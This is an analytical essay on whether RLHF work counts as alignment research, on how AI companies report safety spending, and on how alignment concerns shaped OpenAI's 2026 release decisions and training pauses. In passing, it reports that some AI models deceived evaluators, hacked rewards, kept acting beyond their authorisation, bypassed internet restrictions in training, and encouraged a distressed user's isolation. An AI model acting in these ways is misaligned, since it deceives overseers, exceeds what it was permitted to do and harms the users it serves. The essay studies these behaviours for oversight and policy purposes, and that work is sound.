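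Lambert sees character training as the strongest sign that RLHF has matured. He writes that a philosophical research area loosely called alignment has become "a practical engineering discipline spanning safety, values, and personality". He thinks companies probably value character training more for its appeal to users than for safety. Post-training is also usually the quickest and cheapest stage for adding a feature, so questions about the product quickly become questions about RLHF.

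Personality has commercial value. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were so upset that the company restored the old model for paying customers within about a day. But we can't infer from this why any particular researcher works on character, and Lambert admits the public literature barely covers character training. He also says the same methods can give a model bad traits as easily as good ones.

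In an earlier edition of the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, he defined character training as shaping the manner of a response "rather than the content". The 2026 edition adds values to that definition. The change matters here because making a model sound warmer is mostly product design, whereas changing what it does when a user asks for help with fraud may well be alignment research, even if the same team does both with the same algorithm.

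### Should safety researchers leave RLHF to the companies?

Even if improving RLHF is alignment research, it may be a poor use of an alignment researcher's time. This point came up in a LessWrong discussion where Sam Marks, who was then still learning about the field, responded to a claim that RLHF is actively harmful. According to that claim, RLHF teaches models to look good to their reviewers, so a company could wrongly conclude that it had solved alignment. In a well-known example of this problem, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp a ball learned to look as if it was grasping it.

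Marks replied that nobody could know in advance whether models would learn to deceive people. It would depend on how hard deception was compared with doing the task properly, how well people could judge the results, and how the model generalised from its training. He also pointed out that few people expected RLHF to solve alignment on its own. It might still be useful combined with interpretability, or with AI assistants that help people judge tasks as hard as writing economic policy.

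Another commenter then raised the argument from neglect. Companies would obviously use human feedback, because badly behaved products would embarrass them, so safety researchers should leave improving RLHF to capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, and study the problems it won't solve. The commenter was tentative about this, but later added a more worrying version, that by improving RLHF, safety researchers might help companies release products sooner and free their staff to work on other capabilities.

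Marks agreed with the general rule but saw exceptions. RLHF might be important enough to work on despite the crowding, and safety researchers might try things that product teams wouldn't. His example was Redwood Research's attempt to make a model's harmful outputs far rarer than a product would need. Marks later noticed that Redwood hadn't used reinforcement learning. It had trained a classifier to recognise text in which someone gets hurt, then used it to filter another model's output. But the example still shows that safety researchers can set a target that no customer has asked for.

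Christiano, who also joined the discussion, thought that safety researchers' work had led companies to adopt RLHF sooner, replacing models that weren't really trained to do what people wanted. He thought this let researchers concentrate on the remaining problems, such as mistakes by human judges and rare failures with very high stakes. He also thought that people at the companies now understood those problems better and would be more willing to use solutions developed elsewhere. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because very powerful systems might fail in different ways from weak ones.

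Christiano later gave another reason for doing the basic work first. It is hard to persuade people to study a speculative flaw in RLHF when nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. This was a good argument in 2017, but it is a much weaker defence of routine improvements now that every major AI company has a working system to study.

### A simple model of neglect

A little arithmetic shows how much the neglect argument depends on the researcher's circumstances. Assume that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, N, so that each doubling of N adds the same amount. V is the value of that progress. The gain from one more researcher is then

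gain = V · log((N + 1) / N) ≈ V / N

Suppose 200 people work on RLHF and 10 work on a neglected problem. One more person adds about 1/200 of V to RLHF but 1/10 of V to the neglected problem. For RLHF to be the better choice, progress on it must be about 20 times as valuable. (The exact logarithms give 19.)

That is the answer for an average researcher whom nobody would replace. The table changes one assumption at a time.

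| Researcher's situation | Gain on RLHF | Gain on neglected problem | How many times as valuable RLHF progress must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/200 | 1/10 | 20 |
| Four times as productive on RLHF | 4/200 | 1/10 | 5 |
| One-fifth as productive on RLHF, without access to a frontier model | 0.2/200 | 1/10 | 100 |
| The company would fill the RLHF job equally well nine times out of ten | 0.1/200 | 1/10 | 200 |
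| Tries an unusual approach to RLHF that only five others are studying | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0.5 |

Skill matters a lot, and a specialist like John Schulman might reasonably improve RLHF when a newcomer shouldn't. Access to a frontier model can favour either improving RLHF or working on neglected problems, because some of those problems also require one. The last row shows why Marks's exception is appealing, but V there is the value of that one approach, which may be much smaller than the value of RLHF as a whole.

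The phrase "companies would pay for it anyway" describes the fourth row. It is a stronger objection than crowding because, even in a small field, a researcher adds little by taking a job that someone equally good would have done. The objection doesn't apply if the replacement would have used the job differently, for instance by never looking for rare failures. A safety researcher therefore has the weakest case for joining a post-training team if they do exactly what the product manager wants.

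The numbers of researchers in this example are invented. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, estimated that there were 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, but that estimate doesn't show how the alignment researchers divided their time. The count of conference papers gives a better idea, with about 17 on alignment training for every one on agent foundations, although counting papers is a poor substitute for counting researchers.

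The model also leaves out three important factors. A problem may have only ten researchers because nobody can make progress on it, in which case its V is low. Some problems need a large team before anything works, so the first few people achieve less than a logarithm predicts. And the gain on RLHF could be negative if the work mainly speeds up dangerous AI.

### Christiano's test

Christiano doesn't think that every improvement to RLHF is alignment research. In January 2023, in the same defence of his early work, he wrote that the field should reject any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and that a project needs an argument that it helps with important failures. This test doesn't depend on who pays for the research or whether it improves a product, and Christiano expected a lot of the work he favoured to make AI more useful.

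He gave four kinds of example:

- Making models reliable where developers can't train on the situations they will meet, or where even very rare failures matter.
- Getting more correct answers on questions that human judges can't easily assess and that have no other source of feedback.
- Fixing clear cases in which a model seems to "know" the truth, or what people want, but does something else.
- Creating small, controlled versions of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well until it can overpower its overseers.

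The last kind is contentious. One critic imagined researchers who reward a model for exploring to see whether it will eventually seize control of its own reward. The experiment might teach them something about betrayal, but it might also show everyone that rewarding exploration makes models more capable. Christiano thought that weak systems could have the same motives for betrayal as strong ones, and that studying several cases would therefore help people prevent it later.

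Researchers still have many failures to study. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that the safety training models receive after pretraining is shallow. In one experiment, ten harmful examples undid it. In another, researchers hid bad behaviour in a model, and the behaviour survived RLHF. A small improvement in average user ratings would not address either problem.

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how the test works in practice. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a public version of character training that uses Constitutional AI. Lambert, a co-author, reports that it held up better than prompting the model to adopt a character. In one example, versions of a small Llama model all refused to say where to buy steroids, but each in its own style. These differences in style would not pass Christiano's test, but the method could if someone used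 it to train a trait such as honesty and showed that the trait survived in situations unlike the training data.

Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper on the "Assistant Axis" has a better claim to being alignment research. As Lambert describes it, they recorded a model's internal activity as it played more than 275 characters, and found a direction that separates its usual assistant persona from the rest. The model could drift away from that persona during long, emotional conversations. When a simulated user in distress asked whether it could be just the two of them forever, the model replied that it wanted that too. When the researchers limited how far its activity could move along that direction, the model instead warned the user against isolation.

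The better answer came without retraining, which suggests that the model could already give it but was doing something else. This fits Christiano's description of a clear alignment failure fairly well. A company would have good commercial reasons to fix it, so the paper is a counterexample to the idea that useful product research can't be alignment research. The paper is weaker evidence about models that deliberately mislead their evaluators, because the experiment didn't involve any.

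*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) passes for a different reason, because it tests how much later training can repair. The researchers compared four versions of a model, some of which were pretrained on different writing about AI. All four then received the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons, including many examples about safety. The versions pretrained on positive writing about AI were still better aligned than the baseline models. The researchers used direct preference optimisation instead of RLHF, so a frontier company's full training process might remove more of the difference. Testing this would be a good project for an alignment researcher, but a product team whose model already satisfies its customers has little reason to do it.

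## Do companies count feedback tuning as safety spending?

If improving RLHF is alignment research, a company can reasonably count its cost as safety spending. Critics suspect that companies do this, and so appear to spend heavily on safety while paying for work that helps sell their models. Nobody can confirm this from company accounts, because no frontier AI company appears to publish a safety budget that explains what it includes. But OpenAI has released two figures, a headcount and a promise about computing power, that show how much the size of a company's safety effort depends on what counts as safety.

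### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares how nine AI companies handle safety. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade the companies using evidence on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. None of the indicators measures the money, computing power or staff devoted to safety. The two closest cover a company's technical safety research and its support for research elsewhere. Five of the nine companies responded to the institute's survey, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The institute also reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

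Outsiders have tried to estimate staff numbers from companies' published research. One acknowledged that the totals for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low because both had been growing quickly.

OpenAI's safety headcount became public in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, put it at about 200, according to the brief news item *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He described a Safety Systems team that works on guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness team, an alignment team that helps train models to fit human values, a model policy team that writes the specification for model behavior, and other teams that carry out investigations.

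Kolter's list, as reported, doesn't include the Post Training team, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, that OpenAI counts all its feedback tuning as safety work. But the alignment team helps to train models, and Safety Systems has used rewards based on written rules, so the 200 probably include some people who do feedback tuning. Without a breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether there are ten of them or a hundred.

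The breakdown matters even more for research on future AI. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people at the company were working on AGI safety in August 2024. Kolter's figure of 200, less than two years later, included many other jobs, so it doesn't mean that this research had grown tenfold. He said that other teams now did some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but that could be a small amount.

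Anthropic's announcement about its 150 transferred engineers has a similar problem, since it combined security with reliability and privacy. Grants to outside researchers are much easier to interpret. In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent alignment research. The amount, recipient and purpose are public. OpenAI has released nothing as clear about its internal alignment spending.

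### The 20 per cent pledge

When OpenAI launched Superalignment in July 2023, it promised 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", rather than to safety in general. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute, including those that would scale methods up for deployment. It separately described its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models.

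The promise was hard to check, even setting aside the question of what counted as safety. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

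Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. On the most generous reading, this research would get 20,000 of them for all four years. At 5 per cent a year, it would get 5,000. On the third reading, it would get 1,000 to 2,000 until mid-2026, then 14,000 to 17,000 for the last year. The wording also based the share on chips OpenAI had already secured, so if the company later had a million, this research would get 2 per cent of them even on the most generous reading.

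Six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received close to the promised share of computing power, however the promise was interpreted. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for more between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published its weak-to-strong experiment, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

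Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Their account is credible mainly because it fits the complaint Jan Leike made under his own name.

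Five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, then wrote to OpenAI. In the letter, which Schatz's office published as *Letter to OpenAI*, they asked what steps the company was taking to meet its 20 per cent commitment and, if it did not intend to meet it, what percentage it was actually giving to AI safety research. An answer to the second question would have been useful here.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter at the end of July 2024. He said the company would keep its promise to put 20 per cent of its computing resources into safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also said OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated the commitment the next day, promising at least 20 per cent to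 "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces.

OpenAI was partly right about its own wording. It had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute, so a shortage at Superalignment doesn't prove that the company as a whole broke its promise. But the purpose had changed in the 2024 wording. Training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, which OpenAI could count under that wording, though it would be a stretch to call it work on superintelligence. OpenAI could probably count much of its RLHF too, since it had presented InstructGPT in 2022 as alignment research applied to a product.

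This is the closest the public record comes to supporting the critics' accusation. OpenAI broadened a safety commitment enough that it could cover feedback tuning, but nobody has shown that the company counted feedback tuning toward it. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its original promise if that promise let the company meet most of it late in the period. Outsiders could confirm this only if OpenAI published its figures.

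### What feedback tuning costs

If OpenAI had counted all of InstructGPT's tuning towards a pledge like this, the tuning would have covered very little of it. OpenAI reported the computing costs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion operations a second. Training the largest InstructGPT model to imitate example answers took 4.9 of them, and reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. The tuning therefore cost

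(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 0.018

or 1.8 per cent as much as pretraining. This agrees with OpenAI's statement at the time that the procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. The company thought that such a small amount of training could teach a model few new abilities, and that it mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had.

These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, for which OpenAI said only that the cost was a fraction of what it had spent on GPT-3. They are also from 2022, and companies now do far more reinforcement learning, so post-training as a whole likely takes a larger share of their computing power. A company that counted all post-training as safety work could claim a much larger share than OpenAI could have claimed for InstructGPT.

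Because tuning cost little and customers liked the tuned models so much, the InstructGPT team argued that spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones, at least for those customers' tasks. The team described this as an investment in alignment and measured its return in customer satisfaction. Critics understandably distrust the label, although the team was comparing ways to improve a model, not reporting a safety budget.

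Feedback tuning has a much larger share when measured by staff, because the work needs a lot of people. An invented company with 1,000 researchers might have 70 who work only on safety and 130 who work on post-training. It could report that 7 per cent of its researchers work on safety if it counts only the first group, or 20 per cent if it counts both. It might also decide that a fifth of the post-training work is about safety, and count 26 of those 130 people. The second column of figures shows what happens when the company hires another 100 people for post-training and nobody for safety.

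| What counts as safety | 1,000 researchers | After hiring 100 for post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 70 safety researchers | 7% | 6.4% |
| Those 70 and a fifth of post-training | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Those 70 and all of post-training | 20% | 27.3% |

Under the broadest definition, the company can announce that safety's share has risen by more than a third in a year when it added no safety researchers. Every figure in the table would be true, so a percentage without a definition is close to useless for judging the critics' claim. The same is true of a trend without a definition, even if the company never changes the definition it uses.

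### The "Safetywashing" study

Since the money can't be traced, another approach is to check whether the results companies present as safety progress are distinct from general progress in AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They began by measuring how capable each model was. They took scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then combined the rescaled scores into one number for each model:

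capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores on the 12 benchmarks, and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along a single line. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, that line captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

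The researchers then compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come first, second, third and fourth in capability, and a safety test swaps only the middle two, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

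Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 80 per cent means a correlation of 0.8, not that capability makes up 80 per cent of the safety score. They found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and they treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, and also compared each one with the computing power used to train the models. The table gives some of the results.

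| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
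| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant benchmarks for RLHF because they measure whether answers suit human preferences, which a reward model also learns to predict. Ren and colleagues concluded that both largely measure a model's capability and the computing power used to train it. A company can improve these scores without making its models safer. Some untuned models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models.

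About half the safety benchmarks had this problem, including some that RLHF's critics might prefer. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, both tracked capability closely, and both tests appear in experiments on scalable oversight. The correlation is less of a problem for those experiments, because a debate experiment might use GPQA to measure how much debate helps people judge answers, rather than how well a model scores on its own.

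Ren and colleagues also describe an argument that current alignment work is really "business alignment". According to this argument, researchers have reduced human values to preferences, and then to preferences about tasks such as summarising, editing and completing code. A model that does well by this standard is good at office work but may not have good values. Ren and colleagues list this argument among several "dubious" ones for and against alignment research, because they distrust verbal arguments in general. But their figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support the factual part of the argument.

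They think company publicity is only one cause. They think research also gets the safety label by association when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even if the same paper with different names on it would pass as ordinary capabilities work. Researchers also have a reason to describe their work as safety when they apply for grants. RLHF's origins make it an obvious candidate for labeling by association, but we can't tell from those origins what a recently trained reward model is for.

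### Capability and safety can overlap

A measure can track capability and still matter for safety. Suppose a newer chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses because it knows more medicine. Patients are better off, even if its developers did no specific safety work. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark of this kind may measure something people want, but they argue that safety researchers should usually leave such problems to the people who make models larger and work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

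That is advice about where to spend effort, and the improvement is still real. For a company's accounts, it is more useful to ask how much the company spent to get safety that greater capability would not have brought anyway.

The study also compared different models with one another, whereas RLHF changes one model. If a company tunes a model and its preference score rises, a correlation across 26 other models doesn't show whether the tuning made it safer. The fair test compares the same model before and after tuning, because size alone doesn't determine what people prefer. InstructGPT's raters, for instance, preferred the small tuned model to a far larger untuned one. Ren and colleagues know about this kind of comparison but doubt that it will protect the public, because companies and later researchers tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark. For example, they mention that Google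 DeepMind had reported part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison.

The study's few comparisons between untuned models and chat models had mixed results. Chat models were worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be right, with calibration error about 11.5 per cent higher on average. More capable models were more sycophantic, but this was almost as true of untuned models, which suggests that feedback tuning wasn't the main cause. The chat models had been through several kinds of tuning, so neither result isolates the effect of RLHF.

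Later studies have mostly supported the view that capability and safety are different things, at least when a test looks for harmful behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models acting as agents took dangerous actions, and found only a weak relationship with their scores on LMArena, the renamed Chatbot Arena. It used those scores to measure general capability, which Ren and colleagues had argued they mostly reflected. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the best Arena scores and one of the highest propensities for dangerous behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored near the top but was much less inclined to behave dangerously than most models ranked above it.

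*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws a more basic distinction between ordinary benchmarks, which measure how well a model does a task, and safety benchmarks, which require a judgment about harm. By that standard, GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2, because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. In the 2024 WMDP results, the more capable models likewise had more knowledge that a weapon-maker could use.

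Even a test that is separate from capability can be a poor measure of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. On one of them, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The three benchmarks that covered the most models ranked the same 18 models differently. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, seemed to be negatively related, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. This is a good reason to be careful with correlations from small sets of models, including the 26 in the 2024 study.

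AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Both test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The agreement suggests that they measure this consistently, but neither is a measure of safety in general.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and concluded that they measured three distinct abilities. One was how strictly a model refuses requests, and stricter models also tended to refuse harmless ones. A single "safety" ability explained only 47 per cent of the variation, compared with 77 per cent for three abilities.

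*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that tests with the same capability label usually rank models in similar ways, but tests with the same safety label often don't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between such tests were frequently close to zero or negative. Because a concept like bias may have several largely unrelated parts, the researchers don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

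These results make it harder for a company to defend a single figure for safety spending with a single safety score. Spending on stricter refusals may not reduce sycophancy, and spending to raise user ratings may not improve either. No one could tell whether the spending had worked unless the company named the risk it was meant to reduce.

### How a company could report it

Some RLHF can reasonably be counted as safety spending. InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3 and, when told to be respectful, wrote less toxic text. Work that achieves this can count even if it also raises revenue, just as an airline can call engine maintenance a safety cost. Tuning that only makes a model more pleasant to use is closer to installing more comfortable seats, which an airline could not reasonably call a safety cost.

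Feedback tuning pays for both the engines and the seats, often in the same training run. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so counting the whole project as safety would have been misleading. Counting none of it would have ignored real reductions in harm. One way to divide such a project is to count only what the safety aims added:

safety cost = cost of the project − cost of the same project without its safety aims

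If a company spends $10 million on tuning a chatbot, and would have spent $8 million without the examples of dangerous requests and the extra testing for harmful answers, it should report $2 million as safety spending. The company would have to estimate the $8 million figure itself, and would be tempted to choose a low one. An auditor could at least check the estimate against the company's data purchases and training runs. The method also doesn't count reductions in harm that are a side effect of making the model more useful, which seems right for a measure of spending, because the company would have paid for that improvement anyway.

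A useful disclosure rule would make companies report these kinds of work separately:

- training meant mainly to make a model more helpful or pleasant to use;
- training and filters meant to prevent harm by current models, such as help with fraud or weapons;
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of models in use;
- research on controlling future systems, including scalable oversight and interpretability;
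- grants and access for outside researchers.

For each kind of project, the company would report money, staff time and computing power, because these measures can differ as much as they did for InstructGPT. It would have to state the total on which each percentage was based and the date of that total, which would have prevented most of the confusion over OpenAI's pledge. Someone who worked on two kinds of project would be counted under each in proportion to the time spent on it. A company might reasonably keep the size of individual training runs secret from competitors, but it could still publish annual percentages.

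The rule should separate spending from claims about results. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that companies claim better safety only when it has improved more than general capability gains would explain. A company could then openly report an expensive project that failed or a cheap one that worked.

Audits alone would not produce these figures. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that some still lacked clear numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Even a strict auditor could confirm that a company had run every test in its framework without asking how many people ran them, or whether the same budget also paid to make its chatbot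 friendlier. Readers of the AI laws and voluntary accords of 2026 should therefore check whether they oblige companies to report resources under fixed definitions.

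## Did RLHF give alignment researchers influence, funding and access to frontier models?

Defenders of RLHF claim it had scientific and institutional benefits that would not appear in a safety budget. They say a working method of learning from human feedback let researchers study problems they could previously only discuss. The claimed institutional benefits include positions with real authority, research funding and access to frontier models. These need separate evidence, because the scientific benefits could be real even if companies ignored alignment researchers.

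### Christiano's case for the early work

Paul Christiano made the scientific argument most fully in January 2023. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it towards actions that people rated highly. People, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate each action by how much they expected to like its consequences. He expected simple versions of this plan to run into trouble, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. Alignment researchers call this second problem a treacherous turn.

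Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought RLHF would fail because human judgments cost too much, so they had little interest in the problems it might run into later. The success of the 2017 experiments weakened that objection. Christiano thought this also helped researchers choose what to work on. In his view, a lot of older alignment research was necessary only if human feedback turned out to be unaffordable, and it didn't address the ways RLHF would really fail.

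More ambitious methods can also reuse parts of RLHF. To train a model by debate, a developer can keep the reward model and the reinforcement learning and change only how people reach their judgments. In recursive reward modelling, developers train assistants that help people judge difficult work, then train a stronger model on those assisted judgments. OpenAI's bug-finding models of 2024 were a small step toward these methods. Christiano considered both methods plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people. He also counts the engineering experience that people gain from building RLHF as a benefit.

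Critics said that RLHF only teaches models to look good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and can also use it to produce that failure on purpose. For example, they could train a model on a weak judge's feedback, then have a better judge check how often the model had fooled the weak one. He also thought that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same visible faults with cruder fixes. The Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiment supports his defense of RLHF, because researchers could not have discovered its poor results on reward models before reward models existed.

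A more serious objection is that training on human evaluations can never work for very capable systems. If so, most of these benefits would disappear, and RLHF would only have given people a false impression of progress. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful argument, but he didn't think anyone had established it. Almost all the difficulties critics describe begin at some unknown level above human ability. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that models would learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures, but weren't strong enough to raise the probability from 50 per cent to 90.

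Published work on scalable oversight grew after 2022, as Christiano's argument predicts, but so did the rest of safety research. His case for the early research is therefore reasonable but hard to confirm. It also assumes that most effective safety work will come from people who study systems close to being dangerous. Only a few companies have such systems, so this assumption leads to the institutional claims.

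### Who has authority over frontier models?

Several people who worked on RLHF now hold senior posts, including Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Christiano on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, was the first author of DeepMind's 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

Their job titles suggest that they could influence decisions but don't show that they have. OpenAI's rules also leave the final decision to its executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Decisions in which a company gave something up are better evidence of influence, and there were several in 2026.

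### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model because tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

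According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. A model that developers reward for finishing hard tasks may learn to get around any obstacle, including those the user put there deliberately.

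Alignment staff clearly had a part in the decision to cancel Astra 6.1. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributed the cancellation to concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. We don't know who made the final choice, or what would have happened if Sam Altman had wanted to go ahead with the launch.

Outside pressure may have contributed. At about the same time, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development. Eight days before the announcement, another OpenAI model had bypassed the company's internet restrictions during training. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case, but it was a bad time to release a model known to go beyond its instructions.

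Altman gave a more ordinary explanation, telling CNBC that the decision was "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right. An assistant that hides what it did is a worse product as well as a less aligned one, so customers and alignment researchers wanted the same thing. OpenAI also hoped to train the same base model further, so it lost a launch but not the whole investment. The episode is good evidence that alignment tests now count in release decisions, but it doesn't show whether a failed test would stop the release of a model that customers loved.

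### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI sacrificed research speed more directly when it paused training. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pauses to the Hugging Face attack in July and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese says that researchers would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements.

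Those requirements imposed significant costs and delays on frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

The attack is a much better explanation for the timing than the standing of OpenAI's alignment researchers. But people who had studied monitoring gave the company a way to respond. In the new system, automated investigators read a model's available reasoning and check what it did. This resembles work from 2025 in which Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and their colleagues used one model to catch another cheating.

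Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, the monitors raised an alert 15 minutes after the research model got past the internet restrictions, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. If the rule covered that run, staff were too slow to stop it after the alert. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environment and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

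During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making future training runs safer. It hopes eventually to write a safety case before each major run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits it can't yet make its own as rigorous.

Much of the advice in the guidelines comes from experience with training by reward. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting a flaw in its tests, adjust the automated graders to penalise such exploits, and keep those graders from seeing the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Christiano expected work on RLHF to produce this sort of practical knowledge. However, the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not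 how staff or customers use the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

They also say the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run. Mowshowitz wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power to stop a run. This arrangement gives the head of safety real power only if a run can't start without their signature.

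By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company wrote that its safety advisory group "may" review its conclusions, which doesn't require anyone to consult the group. It also said it relied heavily on isolation during training because it couldn't yet depend on a model's alignment to prevent harm.

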